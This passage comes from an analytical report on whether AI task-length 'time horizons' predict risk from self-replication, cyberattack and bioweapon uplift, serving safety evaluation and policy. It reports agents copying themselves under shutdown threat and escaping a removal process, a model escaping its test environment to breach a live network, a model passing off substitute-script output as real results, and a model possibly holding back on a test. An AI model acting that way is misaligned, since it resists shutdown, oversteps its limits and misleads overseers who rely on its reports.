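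Air and colleagues think copies could easily outpace defenders, since copying takes under an hour and companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts, and about 14 would succeed at a 6% success rate, the lowest they measured for a link in their chains. But this calculation assumes a steady supply of easy targets and separate removals, whereas a single software update or blocked account could remove many copies at once.

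Shanghai AI Lab ran the tests that come closest to measuring survival. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), agents managed a service on a cluster of computers, and researchers observed whether the agents launched extra copies of themselves when demand rose. Limits on computing resources made some models launch fewer copies, but threats of shutdown could make them start copying themselves again. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses a similar shutdown threat, and according to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models in that study tried to replicate under pressure.

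The lab's updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added a test in which researchers told the agent to keep its service available while an automated process kept removing copies of it. Launching more copies in the same place didn't help, because the process removed those too. The agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process didn't touch.

Of 21 model variants, 18 launched a new copy at least once, but only 7 escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of runs, but in only 40% when it used extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 escaped in 40% of runs and OpenAI's o4-mini never did, although the forum thread lists similar time horizons for them, 68 and 78 minutes. Many of the failing models kept adding copies to the doomed deployment. The solution was short, but the models that failed didn't notice that their approach wasn't working.

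This is still weak evidence about survival, because the agents already had permission to create deployments, nobody had to pay for them, and the process removing copies did not pursue the ones that escaped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that researchers had demonstrated persistence only in certain laboratory settings, and that a large gap remained between those demonstrations and robust persistence. As of June, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of an AI operating outside human control.

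A better test would put an AI against a paid team of defenders on an isolated network and record how many days its copies lasted. The result would depend on the defenders' skill and budget as much as on the AI's, so it would not be a time horizon, even though it would be measured in days.

### The "weeks-long" threshold

Grey and Segerie, citing METR, write that GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is well below the "estimated weeks-long capability threshold" for autonomous replication. But METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives no figure in weeks that regulators could use as a trigger. METR describes the report's 20-hour ceiling as "still below what we consider necessary" for catastrophic risk from research automation or rogue replication.

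The necessary horizon could therefore be 30 hours or 3,000. "Weeks-long" must mean at least two work weeks, or 80 hours, which is four times the ceiling. *algorithmic perfection*, a post on LessWrong, attributes a different requirement to METR, a 50% horizon of 40 hours or more. Neither requirement appears in the November report. If either came from METR's earlier writing, METR left it out of the report, where it would have shown the gap between the ceiling and the necessary horizon.

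The claim therefore doesn't accurately state METR's threshold in that report, though it is compatible with what METR wrote. It also overstates the role of task length in METR's reasoning, which relied heavily on reliability too. A model that completes week-long programming projects half the time could still fail its first identity check and lose its accounts.

A trigger set at a time horizon of 80 hours would come too late to warn of copying. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, copied a model onto poorly defended machines in 81% of its attempts, and a much smaller open model succeeded in a third of its attempts. Nobody knows whether the same trigger would come too early or too late to warn that copies could survive.

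## Human solve times and real intrusions as a scale for cyber risk

Hacking suits the time-horizon method better than replication does, because people hack in competitions and for a living, so researchers can time them. Several groups have used these timings to measure cyber horizons, which are time horizons on offensive hacking tasks. However, published figures for how long hacking takes are measured in several different ways.

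### Four durations

| Duration | When the clock runs | Resembles a time horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve time | While a typical skilled person works on a hacking challenge | Yes |
| First-solve time | Until the fastest team in a competition submits an answer | Only loosely |
| Hands-on time | While intruders are working on a real break-in | Yes |
| Dwell time | From the break-in until someone notices it | No |

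An intruder might break into a company in six hours, wait three weeks for an administrator to log in, and then spend two hours copying files. The hands-on time is 8 hours, or one workday, but the dwell time is at least 21 days (504 hours), which is three times the work-month boundary. A regulator who mistook dwell time for hands-on time would place this break-in at least two bands too high.

Challenge times can contain the same error. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems, reports a human average of 2,440 hours for its slowest challenge, more than a work year, probably because the clock kept running while people slept and did other things. On another challenge, which AI models solved in about a minute, 82% of people succeeded but took 41.6 hours on average. A puzzle that most people can solve is unlikely to need a full week of work.

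"Time horizon" has a second meaning in this field. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses it to mean how long an attacker pursues a goal, including preparation, and takes dwell times from the security company Mandiant as a rough proxy. An attacker can have a long time horizon in this sense even if each task is short.

### From competition times to paid experts

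The first estimates of AI time horizons on cyber tasks relied heavily on first-solve times. Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, lists the fastest team's time on each, from 2 minutes to 25 hours. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined Cybench with four easier sets of tasks and fitted the same kind of curve that METR uses. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software, and the horizon was doubling roughly every five months.

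Much of that tenfold gap may come from using the solve times of winning teams, which are faster than typical professionals and whose members can work in parallel. When a reader raised this on LessWrong, Peters agreed that it could be a significant part of the explanation, because the Cybench times had also anchored the estimates for other tasks. The models were also limited to one attempt at each task and 25 tool calls. But hacking may itself be harder for AI than programming, since one wrong step can ruin an attack without any hint of what went wrong.

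In 2026 the safety research firm Lyptus Research repeated the exercise with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024.

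Projecting Lyptus's trend back nine months, to the newest models that Peters tested, gives a horizon of about an hour, compared with Peters's estimate of 6 minutes. The horizons in the two studies therefore differ tenfold but grow at nearly the same rate. ErnestScribbler found the same pattern in METR's data.

Lyptus's three-hour figure also depends on how many tokens (pieces of words) the models could process. When the limit rose from two million tokens per task to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the current pace, and it moves the model past the workday boundary. A legal trigger based on cyber horizons would have to specify a token budget as well as a success rate. Otherwise, a developer could change which band its model falls in by changing the token budget for the test.

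AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* fixes both the success rate, at 80%, and the token budget, at 2.5 million per task. Experts were timed completing more than a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. By METR's rule of thumb, that would be about an hour at 50%, not far from Lyptus's three hours for stronger models released some months later.

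| Study | Human times | Success rate and limit | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Mostly estimates, with first-solve times for Cybench | 50%, up to 25 tool calls | 6 min | about 5 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Ten professionals took part | 50%, 2 million tokens | about 3 h | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 80%, 2.5 million tokens | 16 min (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

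In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. Its February estimate was shorter, and it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so no one model accounts for the faster trend.

Two models then exceeded what AISI's suite could measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always completed five, and it always completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit. When a model never fails the longest tasks, an evaluator can set a minimum for its horizon but can't tell how much longer the horizon is. AISI therefore couldn't distinguish a model just past the workday boundary from one past the work month. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also found a jump when it combined about fifteen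 cyber benchmarks, putting Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend.

### Attacks on whole simulated networks

A challenge tests one skill in a self-contained setting, but an intruder has to chain many skills together. Evaluators test this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI must work through from a starting point to a goal.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, or about 38 minutes per step. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard, these results would imply success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step. A gain of two percentage points on 38-minute tasks would barely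 show up in a benchmark of single challenges, but it doubles the success rate on the whole attack.

The range can also be used to check the horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours on software tasks, while Lyptus estimated it at about 3 hours on hacking tasks. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the model would have a 38% chance of completing a 20-hour task under the first estimate and a 13% chance under the second. The chance of failing ten independent attempts would then be about 1% under the first and 25% under the second. No publicly released model had finished the range before Mythos Preview did in April, so the shorter, hacking-specific horizon fits better, though only roughly, because repeated attempts are rarely independent.

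Models with downloadable weights fell further behind on these longer attacks. The best one that AISI tested in mid-2026, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on single challenges, but on the range it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The security-testing company Irregular reports in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model often completed the scouting or an early stage of an attack but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios. AISI adds that a model may stall halfway through because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses its way in a long plan. A time horizon is a better guide to the second problem than to the first.

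The designers of AISI's two early ranges deliberately built weaknesses into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The five hours in the headline were the fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI took five months to build the range; some press accounts had compared the five hours with that figure as if it were the time people needed to solve it. Neither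 the five hours nor the five months is a human solve time, so they can't be used to estimate a time horizon.

The result is still impressive. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a success rate of at least 78% on that network, with 95% confidence. The implications for other networks are less clear. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and the range was smaller than most company networks. A configuration error initially gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold. Zero Energy also had automated defences but no security team watching and responding.

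That last omission matters because avoiding detection seems to improve separately from the other skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved every task in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored 52% and 51% on evasion, the skill a watchful defender would test, even though GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

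### How long real intrusions take

Companies that investigate break-ins mostly report how long intrusions take in calendar time. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites figures from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research and incident-response arm. Intruders took an average of nine days to get data out in 2021 and about two days in 2024, and in many cases they took less than an hour.

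Two days of elapsed time could involve very different amounts of work. Someone who runs a few commands and waits might work for an hour, one person on eight-hour shifts would work 16, and three people on those shifts would work 48, which is past the work-week boundary. The drop from nine days to two could come from better tools, less waiting or larger teams, and only better tools would have much to do with task length.

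Calendar time also leaves out any work done before the break-in. The security company ReliaQuest attributes the fastest spread inside networks to careful preparation, such as working out which employees to impersonate or deceive, and expects AI to cut days of this research to hours or minutes. The attackers who stole data from the credit agency Equifax needed months of effort, according to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

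Dwell time is an even worse guide. If a typical attacker has stolen the data by the second day, most of the ten-day median that Air and colleagues used reflects how long defenders take to detect the intrusion. Better monitoring could halve that median even if an AI's time horizon stayed the same, and a hundredfold increase in the horizon could leave it unchanged.

### Two attacks that used AI

In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations. According to *Attack window compression* (2025), a post on a personal security blog, the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including scouting, breaking in, and collecting passwords and data. People stepped in at a few points to tell the agent to continue or stop.

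If that share refers to working time, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets. If it instead counts actions, the few human decisions might have taken most of the thought. METR measured time horizons of between two and three hours for OpenAI's best models in the second half of 2025. A campaign against 30 organisations was possible at that level because people divided it into pieces and decided what came next. On AISI's 20-hour cyber range, someone who handed over one step at a time would need an AI that could do 38-minute tasks.

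People played a much smaller part in the second case. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes what it calls the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. People had set up the test, but in this account the model carried out the intrusion on its own. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, has an interest in calling the threat urgent. Its report also mentions an August campaign in which suspected Chinese government hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in one Asian country.

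People directing such attacks may also need less skill than before, a change that a time horizon doesn't capture. In an earlier RAND study, participants got no statistically significant help from AI tools and almost never succeeded at the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

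### Many small attacks

All this concerns single operations, but an attacker can also do a great deal of damage by repeating a short one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from a type of attack as

number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Cheaper AI raises the first factor, and a longer time horizon raises the second, mostly for long operations. The figures in this table are invented except for the $19,000, which is about the average loss per complaint to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024.

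| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks on many targets | 100,000 | 1% | $19,000 | $19 million |
| Week-long campaigns | 10 | 17% | $10 million | $17 million |

The 17% is the chance that a model with an 8-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task. Doubling the horizon raises that chance to 29% and the expected damage from campaigns to $29 million. It doesn't make the short attacks more likely to succeed if they usually fail because the target lacks the flaw. But halving the price of AI could double the number of short attacks and bring their expected damage to $38 million.

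Prices differ far more than twofold. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on its range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and, among open models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred thousand such runs would cost $8.5 million with Opus 4.6 and $119,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a short attack would need far fewer tokens. DeepSeek's model performed worse on the range but may be good enough for easy targets.

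Zhuo and colleagues argue that this changes whom attackers can afford to attack. Tailoring an attack used to take skilled labour, so criminals either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same generic attack to everyone. An agent that adapts to each victim lets them tailor attacks to many targets. The agent doesn't need expert hacking skills, because failed attacks cost little and the proceeds from a few successes cover them.

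Anthropic's observations of real attackers offer some support for this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) catalogued a year of attacks that used AI and found patterns that challenge the common practice of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or range of techniques. AI-assisted attacks then increased in autumn 2026, when METR's highest time horizon for a public model was still 27 hours. A duty that started at a work week would have covered none of the public models behind the increase. Attackers who preferred open models were using models whose performance on long attacks was closer to that of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had put at under five hours.

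The argument from scale has limits. If a thousand attacks on well-maintained systems have failed, the next one may fail too. Mass attacks are also easy to detect, and one software update can protect every remaining target at once. Many small losses are also a different hazard from a power cut or a stolen state secret. It would take around 52,000 thefts of $19,000 to cause a billion dollars of damage, and a society can probably absorb those more easily than a single billion-dollar disaster.

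Time horizons still matter for small attacks because they help determine which jobs an attacker can repeat at scale. These jobs include scam messages and simple scans at a horizon of a few minutes, and tailored break-ins at poorly defended organisations at several hours. The dangerous range for mass attacks therefore seems to lie between the hour and workday boundaries, or below them, and public models have already passed both.

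### A band for extended campaigns

The case for a higher band is that some operations can't be split into independent short tasks, because each step depends on what the intruder learned in the last. Evidence from cyber ranges supports the idea that these operations require more ability than the separate steps do. GLM-5.2 could start attacks that it could not finish, and GPT-5.6 Sol did well on single skills but never solved Zero Energy.

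A work week looks too long as the start of that band. AISI estimated 20 hours for its first range, and models were finishing it by April 2026. They solved the hardened range in November, when the best public horizons on METR's tasks were still under 40 hours. For an unaided attack on a small, unmonitored network, the hazard horizon was below a work week. When people divided up the work, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, it was a few hours at most.

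Attacking defended targets may require much longer horizons, or an ability that horizons don't measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the time an attack takes among the defenders' advantages. One reason is that every action gives a security team another chance to notice the intruder. If each action has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, an intruder gets through 100 actions unnoticed 37% of the time and through 300 only 5% of the time. An AI that never made a technical mistake would face the same odds. It could improve them by being quieter or by needing fewer actions, but Irregular's flat evasion scores suggest that longer horizons don't automatically make an AI quieter.

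Evaluators could put a security team on the range to test whether models with longer time horizons also last longer against a team that is looking for them. If they do, a band for extended campaigns would have a measured basis. If not, a regulator would do better to test evasion directly. AISI has said that it is adding active defences to its tests, and the next version of Zero Energy will separate breaking in from moving around inside. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) already treats the progress so far as changing the risk for every organisation.

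## Task length and biological weapons

An AI agent can carry out a whole network intrusion because every step happens on a computer. Making a biological weapon takes a lot of physical work that a language model can't do, so the usual worry is that a person will do that work with advice from an AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts such an AI with the internet, which is full of misleading information and can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure.

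### Advice and autonomy

Advice from an AI with a short time horizon can still pose a risk, because each answer can be short even when the project is long. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far of whether AI helps novices. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is almost a work month. Those with access to AI sent about 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes.

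The premises that the AI works autonomously and that task length is the bottleneck therefore do not hold. The risk depends instead on how often the AI's answers are right, and on how well the person can spot the wrong ones and do the physical steps.

An AI that ran the whole project would be a different hazard. It would have to plan the work, obtain materials, operate equipment and recover from failures over weeks. A short time horizon would be good evidence that it couldn't do this.

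### What moved Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

Two decisions from 2025 allow a rough check on this reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger biological safeguards to a new model when their best models had time horizons of only one to two hours on software tasks.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used before. They include more than 100 security controls, mainly against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers. Anthropic adopted them because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. It had not established that the model needed these protections.

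Part of the evidence was a planning exercise that Anthropic describes in the model's system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average. The group that also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%. All participants made critical errors.

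Anthropic's analysis treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk, so Opus 4 was just inside the limit. With the control group at 25%, a ratio of 2.8 means a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's reported average of 63% (plus or minus 13 points). Anthropic judged this too close to rule the hazard out. It associated a ratio of 5 with significant extra risk, but the highest possible ratio was 4, because a perfect score is only four times the control group's 25%.

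Some of the evidence behind the decision concerned autonomous work rather than advice. Anthropic had agents attempt two long virology tasks on a computer, five times each. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one, above the 0.8 at which Anthropic would treat the ability as present, and 0.72 on the other, which was in the uncertain zone. These results raised Anthropic's concern. On a separate set of six computational biology tasks, which Anthropic used to check for a more advanced level of danger, the model was clearly below the level of concern on four.

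OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI already considered its previous models "on the cusp" of that level, and it reasoned that several seemingly minor improvements could together take a model over the threshold.

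Seven of OpenAI's outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model trained not to refuse. They rated its advice about as good as a specialist's but found it weaker on agentic tasks, partly because of technical faults. When the biosecurity group SecureBio asked the model to use a biological design program, the model couldn't install or run it. It wrote substitute scripts instead and presented their output as the program's results. The model's advice also contained errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

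The table compares these decisions with the software horizons given in earlier sections.

| Model | 50% software horizon | Biological safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 h 8 min | Standard |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 20 min | Stronger, as a precaution |
| OpenAI o3 | 1 h 30 min | Not rated "High" |
| ChatGPT agent | – (same family as o3) | "High", as a precaution |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | "High" |

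The first three horizons are too close together for METR's method to tell apart, yet only Opus 4 received the stronger safeguards. Models also seem to have acquired knowledge of biology well before they reached long horizons. Even GPT-4o, from a generation of models with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes, beat the average human score of 40% on OpenAI's test of virology troubleshooting.

A trigger at a one-hour horizon would have covered both decisions, along with two models that their developers judged less risky. A trigger at a one-workday horizon would have come about nine months after Anthropic acted. The decisions show that developers can have good reason to worry about a model with a short horizon. Because both companies acted while unsure whether their models were dangerous, the dates don't show when models became dangerous, or whether they had. The one-hour trigger would have worked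 only because models were improving at coding and biology together. A company could change that by training a model mainly on biology.

### Novices in the laboratory

Written plans are an imperfect guide to what people can do in a laboratory, so researchers have also run laboratory trials. The first were very small. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no evidence that AI helped, though both groups did surprisingly well on the basic procedures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 pilot with ten participants, in which the AI group tended to do better, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

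Active Site's trial was much larger, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience randomly divided into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which model the process of making a virus.

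The AI group did better on some individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so its effect could have ranged from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

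The main result is also weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The trial's planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few participants completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and let them do the steps as separate tasks, so someone starting from nothing would have more to do.

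Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that novices needed to see techniques demonstrated. But hands-on skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the AI had often given people bad advice. They reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task that began with a choice of materials and method. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 completed the task. By their count, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the lab work itself was up to 41%, not 21%.

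That choice was made entirely on a computer, where a language model should be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that the older models were also much less reliable when participants wrote poor prompts. Better advice could therefore help novices more in a future trial, even if models could work alone for no longer than before.

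*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, goes further and argues that attackers' inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The good results in Anthropic's pilot and the unexpectedly high success at growing cells support this argument. The very low completion rate for Active Site's core tasks is evidence against it, at least for novices with eight weeks and 2025 models.

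### High test scores, small laboratory gains

AI looks far more helpful in written and computer-based tests. In a note on Active Site's trial, METR (2026) reports that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial tested whether novices could turn that knowledge into laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI outperformed even experts on some computer-based biology tasks.

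| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 | Basic laboratory procedures | No evidence of a benefit |
| Pilot, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory procedures | Better, but too few people to tell |
| Active Site, 2025 | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% on the core tasks; about 1.4 times the success on a typical task |
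| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plan | 2.5 times the score |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Eight sets of computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |

The models in the last three rows come from roughly the same period, so differences in their horizons can't explain why the benefit ranges from 1.4 to 4.16. The kind of work probably explains much of that range. Anterola and colleagues find the same pattern across published results. AI helps a great deal with information and substantially with design, but its measured effect on the full chain of steps is low and uncertain. That effect dipped with Claude Opus 4.6, even though the model's software horizon was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5. The model may have recognised the test and held back, so the dip could be misleading.

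Evidence on newer models is still limited. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials.

The trials in the table also provide little evidence about people who already have training. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who have laboratory experience and can judge its answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that AI can fill gaps in these researchers' knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. More skilled people need less help from AI, so the horizon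 at which a model becomes useful to them could be even shorter.

### Horizons outside software

A software horizon is also a poor guide to what an AI could do in a laboratory by itself. METR reports in its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. OpenAI's best models at the time had software horizons of two to three hours, or 60 to 90 times as long.

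If the ratio for visual computer use still held, a model with a 27-hour software horizon would have a visual horizon of 16 to 40 minutes, in the lowest band. Closing a gap of that size takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about 19 to 24 months at the current pace for software. Nobody knows whether physical skills will improve that fast, since they also depend on robots.

Laboratory work, like network intrusion, takes more elapsed time than hands-on time. An experiment might need 20 minutes of work and 16 hours of waiting. Counting the wait would put the experiment two bands higher, though waiting doesn't make it harder for an AI.

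### Agents that take over more of the work

Task length could matter more if AI systems carry out work as well as give advice. Agents can already run biological software, and they could also order laboratory services or control automated equipment. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming, found that leading agents match or exceed human experts on these tasks. In one demonstration, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a routine procedure for joining pieces of DNA and ran it successfully on a laboratory robot. Its time horizon on software tasks was only 78 minutes, so a single procedure of this kind did not require a long horizon.

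A longer horizon would help more with a large piece of computer work. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, a model with a one-hour horizon has about a 5% chance of completing a design job that needs 20 hours of skilled labour alone, and a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 57% chance. An expert could still use the weaker model by dividing the job and checking each part. A novice often couldn't, so longer horizons may help novices most.

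Automated laboratories could remove some of the physical work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn written requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and fixed some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals, and did not test whether a novice could do dangerous work there. But Turner notes that users of such a laboratory can rely on expertise that others built into it.

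Judgment remains a weakness of AI agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions, although Opus 5.5 typically worked for 35 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra for five. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. LabBench is a company's own benchmark, and a laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one. Still, these models struggled with single decisions even though they came out months after public software horizons had passed a workday.

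Better planning could change this. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, which reports using AI to improve a harmless laboratory procedure, predicted that advances in planning and "task-horizon reasoning" would make such work easier. An agent that could order an experiment, read the result and choose the next one for weeks would come much closer to meeting the premises about autonomy and length. Laboratories could also intervene when the agent placed an order. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that an independent system screen every order from an agent and hold any that look dangerous for human review.

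Software skill could also matter without any laboratory work. Some developers withhold parts of specialised biological AI tools to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. AISI expects this ability to improve as agents get better at coding and research. Rebuilding a tool is a software project, so a longer software horizon could weaken this safeguard even if the model's biological advice did not improve.

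## Do time horizons predict dangerous-capability scores?

Tests of a model's ability to hack or to help with pathogens are expensive to run, and Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often use private tests that outsiders can't check. A regulator could skip many of these tests if models with longer time horizons reliably scored higher on them.

The simplest test is to calculate the correlation between time horizons and hazard scores across a group of models. The correlation is 1 when the two rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A high correlation can mean very little, because almost every ability of AI models has improved over time, so any two abilities will correlate across models released years apart. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age, but height would not show which ten-year-old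 in a class knows the most words.

Epoch AI illustrates the problem with METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark.

### Five invented models

The models and scores in this table are invented. Each trend is the best-fitting straight line over time, using the logarithm of the horizon.

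| Invented model | Release | Horizon | Horizon on trend | Distance from trend | Hazard score | Score on trend | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | 15 min | 7.5 min | +1 doubling | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| B | Year 2 | 15 min | 30 min | −1 doubling | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| C | Year 3 | 1 h | 2 h | −1 doubling | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| D | Year 4 | 16 h | 8 h | +1 doubling | 45 | 55 | −10 |
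| E | Year 5 | 32 h | 32 h | 0 | 80 | 70 | +10 |

Release year predicts the hazard score better than the horizon does, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.90 for the logarithm of the horizon. Once the trend over time is removed, the correlation between horizon and hazard score is zero, because multiplying each model's distances from the two trend lines and adding the results gives 5 + 0 + 5 − 10 + 0 = 0. The −10 comes from Model D, which has twice the horizon expected for its year but a hazard score 10 points below trend.

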